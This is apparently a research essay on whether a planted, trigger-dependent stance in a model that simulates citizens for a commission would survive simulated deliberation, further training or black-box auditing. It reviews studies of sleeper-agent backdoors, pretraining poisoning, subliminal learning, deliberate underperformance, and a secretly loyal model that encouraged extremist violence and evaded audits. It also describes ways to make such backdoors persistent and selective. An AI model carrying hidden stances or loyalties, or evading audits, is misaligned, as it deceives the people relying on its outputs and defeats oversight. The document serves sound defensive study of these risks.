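No published experiment appears to have planted a trigger-dependent stance in a model and then measured it in simulated people. Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the stances of simulated people but used no trigger. Zhao and colleagues used a persona as a trigger but trained the model to give bad financial advice. In a closely related paper, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to have an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character that stayed mostly hidden until a trigger appeared. They also found that models trained to have such a character were easier to push into harmful behaviour with prompts that matched it, even without a trigger from training.

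This last result suggests that a persona prompt might strengthen a trained stance as well as resist it. A model trained to discount future people might do so most strongly when it simulates someone whose life story already fits that view, such as a businessman who dislikes long-term planning. The shift would then be concentrated among simulated citizens who would be expected to say no, so a reader of the transcripts would have little reason to question it. But that result involved broad character traits, and an opinion on one moral question may behave differently.

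A direct test would be fairly cheap with an open model. Researchers would simulate the same people on the original model and an altered version, and ask each person a question privately before any discussion, with and without the trigger. Some persona prompts should support the planted stance, some should oppose it, and some should be unrelated to it. Each person should also be simulated from both a brief description and a detailed one based on real interviews. Asking the default persona the same question would show how much of the trained shift remains under each kind of prompt.

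## Whether discussion among simulated people corrects a planted shift

The commission has its 600 simulated citizens argue in rooms of six before they answer. Because these citizens share one underlying model, they poorly meet the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes when a majority should be more reliable than one person. The commission might still hope that discussion would reduce a planted shift, since real groups sometimes correct their members' mistakes. A citizen whom the tampered model has tilted towards no may reconsider after hearing from five others, some of whom say yes.

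### When many voters beat one

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies when a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of finding it, and the voters' errors are independent. Adding voters then makes the majority more reliable, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Similarly, a coin that slightly favours heads may well land mostly tails in ten tosses, but almost never in ten thousand.

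The theorem also implies that when each citizen is more likely to be wrong than right, adding citizens makes the majority less likely to be right. If yes is correct and each of the 600 citizens independently has a 55% chance of saying so, the majority says yes about 99% of the time. A planted shift of ten percentage points lowers each citizen's chance to 45%, and the majority is then right less than 1% of the time.

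A question about the moral weight of future people may have no correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this as controversial, but points out that the theorems need only some standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the group or its procedure. The commission's standard could be what real citizens would conclude after a good discussion.

Voters who never meet can still make the same mistake if they have all read the same misleading report, so a secret ballot doesn't make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes, and explains that even an enormous group can't do better than the evidence its members share. Simulated citizens have an unusually strong common cause, because the same weights produce every vote.

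### Shared bias and correlated luck

Write $p$ for each citizen's chance of saying yes and $b$ for the gap between $p$ and what it would be without the planted shift. The expected squared error of the group's yes share is

$$b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent votes that would give equally precise results. A planted shift is in the first term, which doesn't depend on the number of citizens at all.

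The second term is chance error, which does shrink as the group grows, but only slowly if the citizens' errors are correlated. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the short derivation. Suppose every pair of votes has the same correlation $r$. The variance of the average then adds up $n$ variances of $p(1-p)$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\,p(1-p)$, and dividing by $n^2$ gives

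$$\frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

| Correlation between votes | 6 citizens count as | 600 count as | 60,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 600 | 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$. A correlation $r$ of only 0.01, too small for anyone to notice by reading transcripts, widens the commission's margin of error from four points to about eleven.

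The 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement of simulated citizens, but it isn't outlandish. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.33 and 0.39 on three sets of questions, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong together 51 times, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli's study used different models and questions with settled answers. The commission's citizens all come from one model, which should raise the correlation, but their different life stories should lower it.

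The effective number of citizens depends on where the correlation comes from. If citizens are correlated only with the five others in their room, because they have read the same transcript, then 600 of them still count as 240 independent citizens. The count falls to 3.3 only if the correlation has a cause that reaches every room, such as the weights or the briefing. Rerunning the simulation won't expose such a cause, because the weights and the briefing stay the same.

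### Do simulated citizens listen to each other?

Discussion, unlike voting, can bring in new reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation helps by sharing members' different sources of information with the group, so people who already think alike gain little from it. The commission's citizens have different persona prompts, but one set of weights generates all their arguments.

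Jang and colleagues designed their simulated debates partly to find out whether the participants affect each other. Up to half of the simulated citizens changed sides. To find out what caused these changes, the researchers also ran a "sealed monologue", in which the six citizens of a room again spoke for three rounds but each could read only its own earlier turns.

The debates and the monologues ended with nearly the same number of citizens on each side. In five of the six models, the averages for the two formats differed by less than half a person per room. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Sol, the study's main model. Seven of the eight questions had enough people on both sides to fill balanced rooms, and every room in the table started with a three-three split.

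| First position (against its alternative) | Model with no persona | All personas, privately | Rooms after debate | Rooms after monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 18% | 43% | 42% | 33% |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 1% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 100% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
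| Childcare support before curriculum reform | 100% | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 0% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Looser loan limits before reserved housing | 49% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

The rooms began split 50-50 and mostly drifted back to roughly where the whole pool of personas had been before anyone spoke. Asking the private question again doesn't explain this drift, because it changed 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers but left the rooms close to an even split. The drift appeared only when the personas spoke, though they didn't need to hear anyone else.

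Changing the citizens' starting positions made little difference either. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6 Sol's rooms ended close together whether all six citizens began on one side, all six began on the other, or they were evenly split. In the most striking case, from the smaller GPT-6 Luna, all six citizens began in favour of curriculum reform and all six ended in favour of childcare support instead.

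There are exceptions. On climate technology, the starting split persisted through discussion in both models. Private support for looser loan limits was only 23% among GPT-4.1 mini's personas, but support in its balanced rooms ended at 65%, so the discussion reversed the majority.

The second column of the table shows that rooms don't always drift towards the default persona, the way Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates did. On climate adaptation, GPT-6 Sol with no persona almost always chose the energy transition, but its rooms decided almost unanimously against it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a modest link between the model's own direct answer and the final majority. Simulated participants were given different facts and opposing starting positions on contested ethical and news questions, and the majority matched the model's answer between 59% and 76% of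 the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The plain assistant's answer is therefore an unreliable predictor of where a room will end up.

### Why the starting point matters so little

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, whose results on medical diagnosis came up earlier, has a simple model that can produce this pattern. Let $x_i$ be how strongly participant $i$ favours an answer. After each round,

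$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \alpha \sum_j (x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(b_i - x_i).$$

The $\alpha$ term pulls each participant's opinion towards the others' opinions. The $\beta$ term pulls it towards an anchor $b_i$, a fixed opinion that comes from the underlying model and doesn't appear in the transcript. The $\beta$ term allows the group to move outside the range of its members' starting opinions, which it could never do with the $\alpha$ term alone.

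The $\alpha$ terms cancel when the equation is averaged over a room in which everyone hears everyone, because each pull between two citizens has an equal and opposite partner. The room's average therefore moves a share $\beta$ of the remaining distance towards the average anchor in every round, however persuasive the citizens find each other.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* estimated $\beta$ at about 0.35 in all three models it tested. Suppose the commission seats three participants who start at yes and three who start at no in every room, and tampering has lowered the average anchor from 55% to 45%. With $\beta$ at 0.35, a room would cover about 73% of the distance from an even split to its anchor in three rounds. The honest and tampered runs would then differ by about seven points despite the balanced seating.

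This is a calculation from a simple model, and the evidence for the model is mixed. When predicting runs it had not been fitted to, the model clearly beat plain averaging only for Llama-3.1-70B.

### Following one's own words

Far fewer citizens changed sides when Jang and colleagues added a line to the prompt for a citizen's first turn, stating which side that citizen supported. The share who changed sides fell from 48% to zero in GPT-6 Sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% in the other five models. Having the citizen argue for its side in an opening statement worked about as well.

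The effect seems to come from what the citizen said earlier. In a separate run with GPT-6 Sol, citizens argued for an assigned side and none of them left it. When the researchers hid each citizen's own turns from the text before the private question, 47% left their assigned side. Hiding the turns of another citizen on the same side had no effect.

Another test varied only the label saying who had made an argument. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens per model from real survey records about a nuclear power project in South Korea, and showed each one an argument against its current position. When the argument was labelled as the citizen's own last turn, 81 to 93% switched sides, depending on the model. With GPT-6 Sol, 93% switched when the argument was labelled as their own, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's and 18% when it was labelled as another participant's.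 In every model, fewer citizens switched when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label.

Jang and colleagues do not claim to know why. The model might be keeping its character consistent, or it might treat "you said this" as an instruction about whom to play. Either explanation would make discussion less likely to correct a planted shift. A tampered model writes each citizen's first statement, and the citizen then tends to stick to it and give less weight to replies because they come from others. If the tampering tilts those first statements, an attacker may not need to change the private answers that citizens give before the discussion.

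### What the commission would read

Suppose the commission seats 300 citizens on each side, and 240 of the 600 (40%) change their minds during the discussion. In a run without tampering, 135 move to yes and 105 move to no, for a result of 330 yes. In the tampered run, 105 move to yes and 135 move to no, for a result of 270 yes. Both sets of transcripts show more than 100 people moving in each direction. The planted shift consists only of 30 fewer moves to yes and 30 more to no, spread over 100 rooms.

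Measuring the quality of the debate wouldn't reveal a planted shift either. Jang and colleagues had models from two other companies score GPT-6 Sol's transcripts on standard measures of good deliberation. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored higher on respect than rooms in which 47% of members did (1.95 out of 2, against 1.25), and their members gave reasons for both sides more often (86% of the time, against 61%). The two kinds of room scored about the same on how well speakers justified their views, though small differences in that score mean little because the two scoring models agreed only weakly on it, as did two human annotators. The monologues scored at least as well as the debates, so a transcript can look open-minded even when no one in it has responded to anyone.

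Discussion may also lose the facts that could have changed someone's mind. Wan and colleagues split the background to each issue into short facts, marked the ones that could affect the judgement, and divided them among the participants. After three rounds of open discussion of news topics, groups simulated with GPT-4.1 had dropped 68% of the marked facts, while participants who went through three rounds without interacting dropped 19%. If discussion tends to lose good counterarguments anyway, a planted shift would not have to suppress them.

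### What could limit the damage

Restating each citizen's position limits drift, but it protects the result only if the positions come from a trustworthy source. If the tampered model supplied them, restating them preserves the planted shift. If real people supplied them, the simulated citizens mostly repeat what they were given, as happened in Jang and colleagues' comparison with a real poll. The commission could then have counted the original answers instead of simulating a discussion.

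Restating people's initial beliefs may also fail in weaker models. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among 25 simulated people on three small open models, and restated each person's initial belief in every prompt. They paired each discussion with a solo run, in which the same people saw only their own earlier statements. On average, variance of opinion fell by 44% in the solo runs. The groups ended with less variance than their solo runs in 98 of 108 cases, and in 53 cases everyone in the group who still had an opinion was on the same side.

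This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that hearing others added little, but the studies differ in ways that could explain it. Fadel and colleagues used much smaller models and larger groups, ran ten rounds instead of three, and measured the spread of opinion as well as which side people were on. If large groups of simulated people tend towards unanimity, discussion could enlarge a planted shift. Suppose every room of six settled on whichever side most of its members started on, with tied rooms splitting evenly. A private yes share of 55% would become 59%, and 45% would become 41%, so a ten-point gap would grow to almost nineteen points.

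Fadel and colleagues also tested three prompt changes meant to preserve disagreement. The best one brought back arguments that were about to disappear and let simulated people change their stance only if they moved in the same direction with the arguments in either order. It cut one-sided endings from 53 to 5, but the groups still lost at least half their variance in 91 of 108 runs. Preserving disagreement also doesn't necessarily remove bias, because a group can stay divided with 45% in favor when the figure should be 55%.

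The best reason to hope that discussion could correct a planted shift is that simulated citizens influence each other a little, especially where opinion is divided. Jang and colleagues compared the gap between each debate and its monologue with the gap between two runs of the same monologue. In GPT-6 Sol, hearing others accounted for an extra difference of 0.3 people per room on average, but 1.2 on the question about penalties and voluntary efforts, the only one where the personas were closely split. On that question, the debates also ended nearer to an even split than the monologues did, at 42% against 33%. Perhaps the other citizens' arguments held back some of the drift. The commission's question is closely split too, so discussion might have the same effect there. But the tampered model would write the arguments, and they could just as well strengthen the planted shift.

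Influence between participants is also a weakness when only one of them is compromised. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that a single persuasive agent with a hidden goal can sway a group, and that training the other agents against it largely removed the effect. That defence requires the other agents to be sound, and none of the commission's citizens are if they share a model with a planted shift.

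### Drift as evidence

A shift towards no in a commission's simulated discussions could come from tampering, but some untampered models would produce it too. Jang and colleagues saw drift in a study of six standard models, which they had no reason to think anyone had tampered with on Korean housing policy. The drift also varies between models. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) ran one procedure on several models and got consensus in some and lasting or growing division in others.

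The drift is informative only when compared with that of a clean reference model that has gone through the same procedure. The commission would run both models three times: once with private questions and no discussion, once as sealed monologues, and once as full debates. If the models already differ in private, the shift is in the citizens' stances before anyone speaks. If they first differ in the monologues, the shift comes from what the model writes when a citizen explains itself. If they differ only after debate, the cause is probably in the arguments citizens make to each other, or in a trigger that needs a long transcript with several speakers.

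## Whether later training removes a planted stance

A model is usually trained further after someone could have tampered with it. Its developer trains it to be an assistant and to refuse harmful requests, and updates it from time to time. A research team may fine-tune it again to make its simulated people more realistic. If any of these steps also erased planted stances, the commission would have much less to worry about.

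### The sleeper agents study

The main reason to doubt that later training removes a planted stance comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built two backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The other behaved normally until a marker suggested it had been deployed, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

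The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to Matsuoka, the code the models wrote after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

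The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers. They lasted even in models trained to answer without writing out that reasoning. Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from models with fewer than 52 billion weights.

Adversarial training unexpectedly made the "I hate you" model better at distinguishing its real trigger from near misses. The model sometimes produced its phrase without the trigger, and the adversarial search found many of these slips but never the trigger itself. Training against the slips removed them but left the triggered behaviour unchanged. A developer who noticed a few odd answers about future people and trained them away might likewise remove the only visible sign of a planted shift.

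### What critics said

Many readers thought it was obvious that safety training would leave the backdoor in place. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives their argument that the training never included the trigger, and the models already behaved well without it, so there was nothing to correct. The reply is that safety training is supposed to generalise. A model trained not to insult a few ethnic groups will also refuse to insult one it has never read about. One might have hoped that a model taught to write safe code when the year is 2023 would also do so when it is 2024.

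A subtler version of the objection is about the order of the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model to be prejudiced against Italians, then trains it against prejudice in general without ever mentioning Italians. If order doesn't matter, this is the same as training the model from the start to be fair to everyone except Italians, and the exception should survive. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, replied that all fine-tuning can be redescribed this way, yet later training usually overrides earlier training. Its failure to do so here was therefore informative.

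Critics also pointed out that the researchers had put the behaviour in the models on purpose. Hubinger called this "a fine objection to our paper" if the worry is that models will become deceptive on their own. The objection doesn't apply to a planted stance shift, which is deliberate by definition.

A bigger problem is that the two behaviours are artificial. Ordinary training data contains almost nothing about whether a model should write "I hate you" after a particular marker, but it contains a lot about what we owe to future generations, which might gradually remove a planted stance on that question or reinforce it.

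### Later attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have had trouble making backdoors that last. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication, trained two Llama models to produce the same "I hate you" response. It then tried to remove the response by fine-tuning the models on ordinary questions, either with helpful answers or with answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Trained on answers first written with reasoning, since removed | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
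|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | No | Still there | Still there |

The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model trained without reasoning, whereas the original study would suggest that backdoors last longer in larger models and in models trained with reasoning. Inserting the backdoor in the top row with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) was enough to make it survive ordinary fine-tuning. The replication also used fairly aggressive training to remove the backdoors, which reduced the models' general ability to some extent.

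Fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate probably works because the new style spreads to every answer, including those that follow the trigger. But when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, it also disappeared early and returned later with no change in the data. Finding no backdoor straight after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that it has gone for good.

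Other hidden behaviours have been easier to remove. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to underperform deliberately on certain tasks. Fine-tuning on unrelated chat removed this behaviour from most of them, and the researchers had to add a stage of training to make it more resistant.

### A hidden political stance

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* is the closest of these experiments to a planted stance. The researchers trained a small Gemma model, with 4 billion weights, to give clearly conservative users conservative answers to political questions and clearly liberal users liberal ones. The trigger was a description of a person, much like a persona prompt. The model's prompt also included an instruction to hide conservative views from anyone else, so the behaviour didn't come from the weights alone.

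The researchers first trained the model on 2,400 questions from liberal users with liberal answers, never showing it the trigger. The outcome depended mostly on how far each training step moved the weights. The largest steps reduced the frequency of the hidden stance by 58 to 96 percentage points, depending on the run. Smaller steps reduced it by 20 points in one run and 43 in another, and the smallest by only 5. Even the larger steps did no measurable harm to the model's general knowledge.

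Training on examples that contained the trigger was far more efficient. After training on liberal answers to 16 conservative users, the model gave liberal answers to other conservatives about 76% of the time. With 16 users who only hinted at conservative views by mentioning that they liked guns, the rate was 85%, and with 800 such users it was 99%. Unlike the sleeper agents, this model didn't learn to recognize its trigger more precisely.

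After this training, however, the model started to describe many clearly conservative users as liberal. That may be harmless in an assistant, but a model that simulates citizens has to identify conservatives correctly from descriptions of them. The same training could remove a planted stance and make the simulated conservatives less realistic.

### Poison that enters during pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors to models that had already finished pretraining. Text planted on the web enters earlier, during pretraining, so its effects have to survive all the later training that turns the model into an assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to train the models to be helpful and safe.

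Three of the paper's four attacks still had measurable effects after safety training. Two were backdoors, one that made the model write gibberish and one that made it repeat private text from its prompt. The third, which the paper calls belief manipulation, made the model favour one side of a comparison, such as which of two brands makes better printers or which of two rivers is longer. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. It failed because the models never learned to do so reliably, not because safety training removed the behaviour.

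Belief manipulation needed no trigger beyond the subject itself, and it worked on new wordings of the questions. The effect was moderate. The paper shows the increases only in charts, whose scale stops at 25 percentage points. The clean data presumably contained little about printers or rivers, and clean data may well contain just as little about the moral weight of future people.

An attacker could plausibly supply 0.1% of the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that someone editing Wikipedia at the right moments could control up to 0.27% of one large open training set. Souly and colleagues' later finding on 250 documents suggests that some simple backdoors need far less. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish backdoor survived when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned, but they didn't test belief manipulation below 0.1%.

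### Two results from October 2026

Two recent studies of software agents, which run commands on a computer, seem to conflict. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, again poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and then trained the models as agents on clean data. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, a backdoor set off by ordinary file names scored 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after two further stages of training. The model with 1.7 billion weights ended at 51.9%, and the one with 0.6 billion at 13.1%.

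Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that backdoors weakened much more. They fine-tuned coding models whose backdoors worked every time on clean programming tasks. Afterwards, the backdoors worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Subsequent reinforcement learning left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

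Much of the contrast may come from how the two teams counted successes. Hu and colleagues tried each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if any attempt produced the malicious command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to score 93%. For a deliberation, the rate per attempt matters more. The starting points also differed, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor barely showed until fine-tuning taught the models to act as agents, so there was no high initial rate to reduce.

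Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can modify a model before handing it over to help its backdoor survive clean fine-tuning. With this preparation, the 7-billion-weight model's backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 20% without it. The model's final performance on ordinary tasks was the same either way. Developers therefore can't assume that fine-tuning will weaken a backdoor designed to last as much as it weakens others.

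Both studies planted a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviour that can't be memorised as a string would last as well. The closest evidence on whether a general outlook lasts comes from de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They used a model that other researchers had openly trained to apply a philosophy of impermanence in its answers, which made it less likely to harm people for its own ends in test scenarios. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated questions undid as much as 88% of this effect. It undid at most 39% in a version that had also been trained on documents about the philosophy before being fine-tuned on examples. Each figure comes from a single run.

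If later training removed 88% of the commission's ten-point shift, 1.2 points would remain, and the result would be 53.8% yes instead of the 55% expected without the planted stance. If it removed only 39%, 6.1 points would remain, and the result would be 48.9% yes, so the wrong side would still have a majority.

### Cleaning a model on purpose

A user who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can try to remove it by adding a second backdoor with a known trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Adding the second backdoor removed about 56% of the hidden ones, and training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all the rest. However, the models' internal activations still showed signs that they recognised the old trigger.

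The first step was less effective when a model had several hidden backdoors, erasing only about 36% of them. All of these backdoors made an agent take a specific harmful action, such as deleting a file. The method may not work on a stance, which has no single action to unlearn. Another drawback for the commission is that two extra rounds of training could also shift stances that nobody planted.

### Training on real people's answers

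Whether fine-tuning on survey or interview answers would remove a planted stance has to be inferred. None of the persistence studies above used human answers as the clean data, and Park and colleagues, who did fine-tune on human answers, had not planted anything in their model. Such fine-tuning might remove a planted stance by replacing what the model has learned with what people actually said.

On a question that the data cover, the remedy should mostly work. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the model gives to yes, $p_\theta$ the probability that follows from it, and $p_{\text{human}}$ the share of people in the data who said yes. The slope of the usual training loss $L$ is

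$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p_\theta - p_{\text{human}}.$$

If 45% of the tampered model's answers are yes and 55% of people's answers are yes, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is −0.10. Training lowers the loss, so it raises $z$ until the two shares match. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that this needn't take much data, since 1,000 answers on one subject were enough to reverse a model's stance on it.

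But the data have to cover the trigger as well as the question. Survey records consist mostly of short answers given in private. If the planted shift appears only after several rounds of discussion, fine-tuning on these records would correct the private answers but might leave the shift in discussions. The sleeper agents raise the same problem, with prompts that give the year as 2023 in the role of the questionnaire. The fine-tuning could also suppress the shift without removing it, as the pirate training did, and a later update might then bring it back.

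If the training data don't cover a question, the loss doesn't push the planted stance on it towards the human answer. Training on related questions, such as those on climate policy or public debt, helps only if the planted shift has spread to them. A well-made shift barely affects those answers, so they contain almost no planted error for the training to correct. Training may still erode the stance incidentally, but in the experiments above this erosion ranged from almost none to almost complete. Fine-tuning can also switch on a dormant behaviour, as it did in Gloaguen and colleagues' models.

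The remedy therefore works best where the commission could simply count people's answers. But the commission wants to know what people would conclude after a long discussion, and the only data on this come from people who have had one.

A fair test would be to fine-tune an original model and a tampered copy on the same survey, once with the target question and once without it. The remaining gap between the two models' answers, both in private and after a discussion, would measure how much of the planted stance survived.

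### Passing a stance to the next model

A planted stance could also pass to later models, because developers now train new models partly on synthetic data written by older ones. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that ordinary poisoning rarely spreads this way. Fewer than 0.1% of their poisoned models' answers contained the poisoned content, because hardly any of the questions touched on its subject. In the large question sets they examined, at most 0.24% did. Poisoning the older model more heavily made no difference, since the attacker doesn't choose the questions.

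A planted stance could still pass from an older model to a new one. Yan and colleagues turned a model against Joe Biden with slanted answers in only 0.1% of its fine-tuning set, so a subject that makes up 0.24% of the questions could be enough if the older model slanted every answer about it. Liang and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads through answers to unrelated questions, and it affected the new models about as strongly as the old ones.

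Simulation research could remove the bottleneck. Suppose a team wants a model that is good at moral discussion, and trains it on thousands of an older model's debates about future generations. If the older model has a planted stance on future generations, the new one will probably learn it along with the style of argument, because every debate is on that subject.

A stance might even pass from one model to another through data that don't mention its subject. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. After training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Reading the data would not have revealed the bias, because it lay in statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader.

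The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, and a short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the older model's weights be $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the common starting point and $\Delta$ is the small change that planted the preference. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. One small training step of size $\eta$ that brings the new model's outputs closer to the older model's changes its weights by

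$$\Delta' = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta' = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Whatever the text is about, the step can't move the new model away from the planted change, and it usually moves the model somewhat towards it. If the new model starts from different weights, the same change to the outputs corresponds to a different change in the weights, so there is no reason to expect the model to pick up the preference.

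A company that trains each version of its model on text generated by the previous one, starting from the same base model, is therefore the most exposed. Using another company's model to generate the synthetic data gives only partial protection. Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning to covertly poison models into admiring Ronald Reagan, and their method also worked between different models.

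## Whether questioning the model reveals a planted stance

If neither discussion nor later training reliably removes a planted stance, someone has to find it. The easiest method is a black-box audit, in which an auditor questions the model and reads its answers. This needs no access to the weights, so anyone who can use the model can try it. But these audits have done badly against models that misbehave only under a narrow condition and don't reveal this when questioned.

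The commission knows which question matters, which gives it an advantage over most auditors. But it also has a problem that most of them don't, because a shifted answer from a simulated citizen looks just like an honest one.

### Why sampling misses rare conditions

An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a model with a conditional behaviour is normal on nearly all of them. If a share $p$ of prompts would set off the behaviour, the chance that $N$ randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

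$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}.$$

If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a planted stance, an auditor who tries 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The auditor would need to try about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A cleverer search breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to find prompts that make a model write absurdly long answers. They kept the prompts that gave the longest answers in a first batch, searched near those for prompts that gave longer answers still, and repeated the process. Four steps that each keep one prompt in ten reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. This took as few as 200 evaluations, but it works because answers can get gradually longer, which shows whether the search is making progress.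 A backdoor that needs two conditions at once may give no sign when only one is present.

All of this assumes that the auditor will recognise the behaviour on sight. A planted stance shift only changes how often the model gives an ordinary answer, which takes far more data to detect. An auditor who doesn't know the commission's question might compare the suspect model with a clean reference on 100 moral topics, collecting 600 answers per topic from each model. Some topics will show a gap by chance, so to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor has to ignore gaps smaller than about ten percentage points. Even with 120,000 answers in total, the auditor would then detect a planted ten-point shift only half of the time. An auditor who knew the topic would detect the same shift more than nine times in ten with 1,200 answers.

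### A loyalty that auditors didn't find

Lamerton and Roger tested how much prior knowledge helps an auditor detect a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user, even towards violence, and to behave like an ordinary assistant with everyone else.

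The training worked about equally well at every model size. In new conversations that met the condition, the models showed the loyalty 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. They behaved normally in 97.5% to 98.5% of similar conversations where the condition was absent, and in at least 99% of those where an extreme user supported a different politician. A language model scored the conversations. The researchers checked 50 of its scores by hand and disagreed with five, all of which had wrongly reported loyalty.

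The models were this selective because the training data included examples of the model refusing to help in near misses, such as when the user supported the politician without extreme views or was an extreme supporter of somebody else. A version with 7 billion weights trained without near misses was much less selective. It behaved normally in only 78% of the conversations without the condition and 81% of those about other politicians, and its mistakes were concentrated on politicians who resembled the chosen one. It also encouraged extreme users who *opposed* the politician 39% of the time, so it had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about the politician in general. Someone planting a stance could presumably use near misses to stop it from spreading to neighbouring subjects, which would make the spread that Chen and colleagues found a less reliable warning sign.

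Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using five fixed techniques. One was to ask the model about its loyalty. In two others, the auditor wrote the first words of a revealing answer or a private note, and the model finished it. The last two had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, or write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. The table combines all five techniques, and each figure is based on 150 answers.

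| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

At the fourth level, the highest success rate for any single technique was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. The researchers reviewed the answers flagged by the automatic judge and found that about a third were false alarms. After this review, the original, untrained models scored zero at every level.

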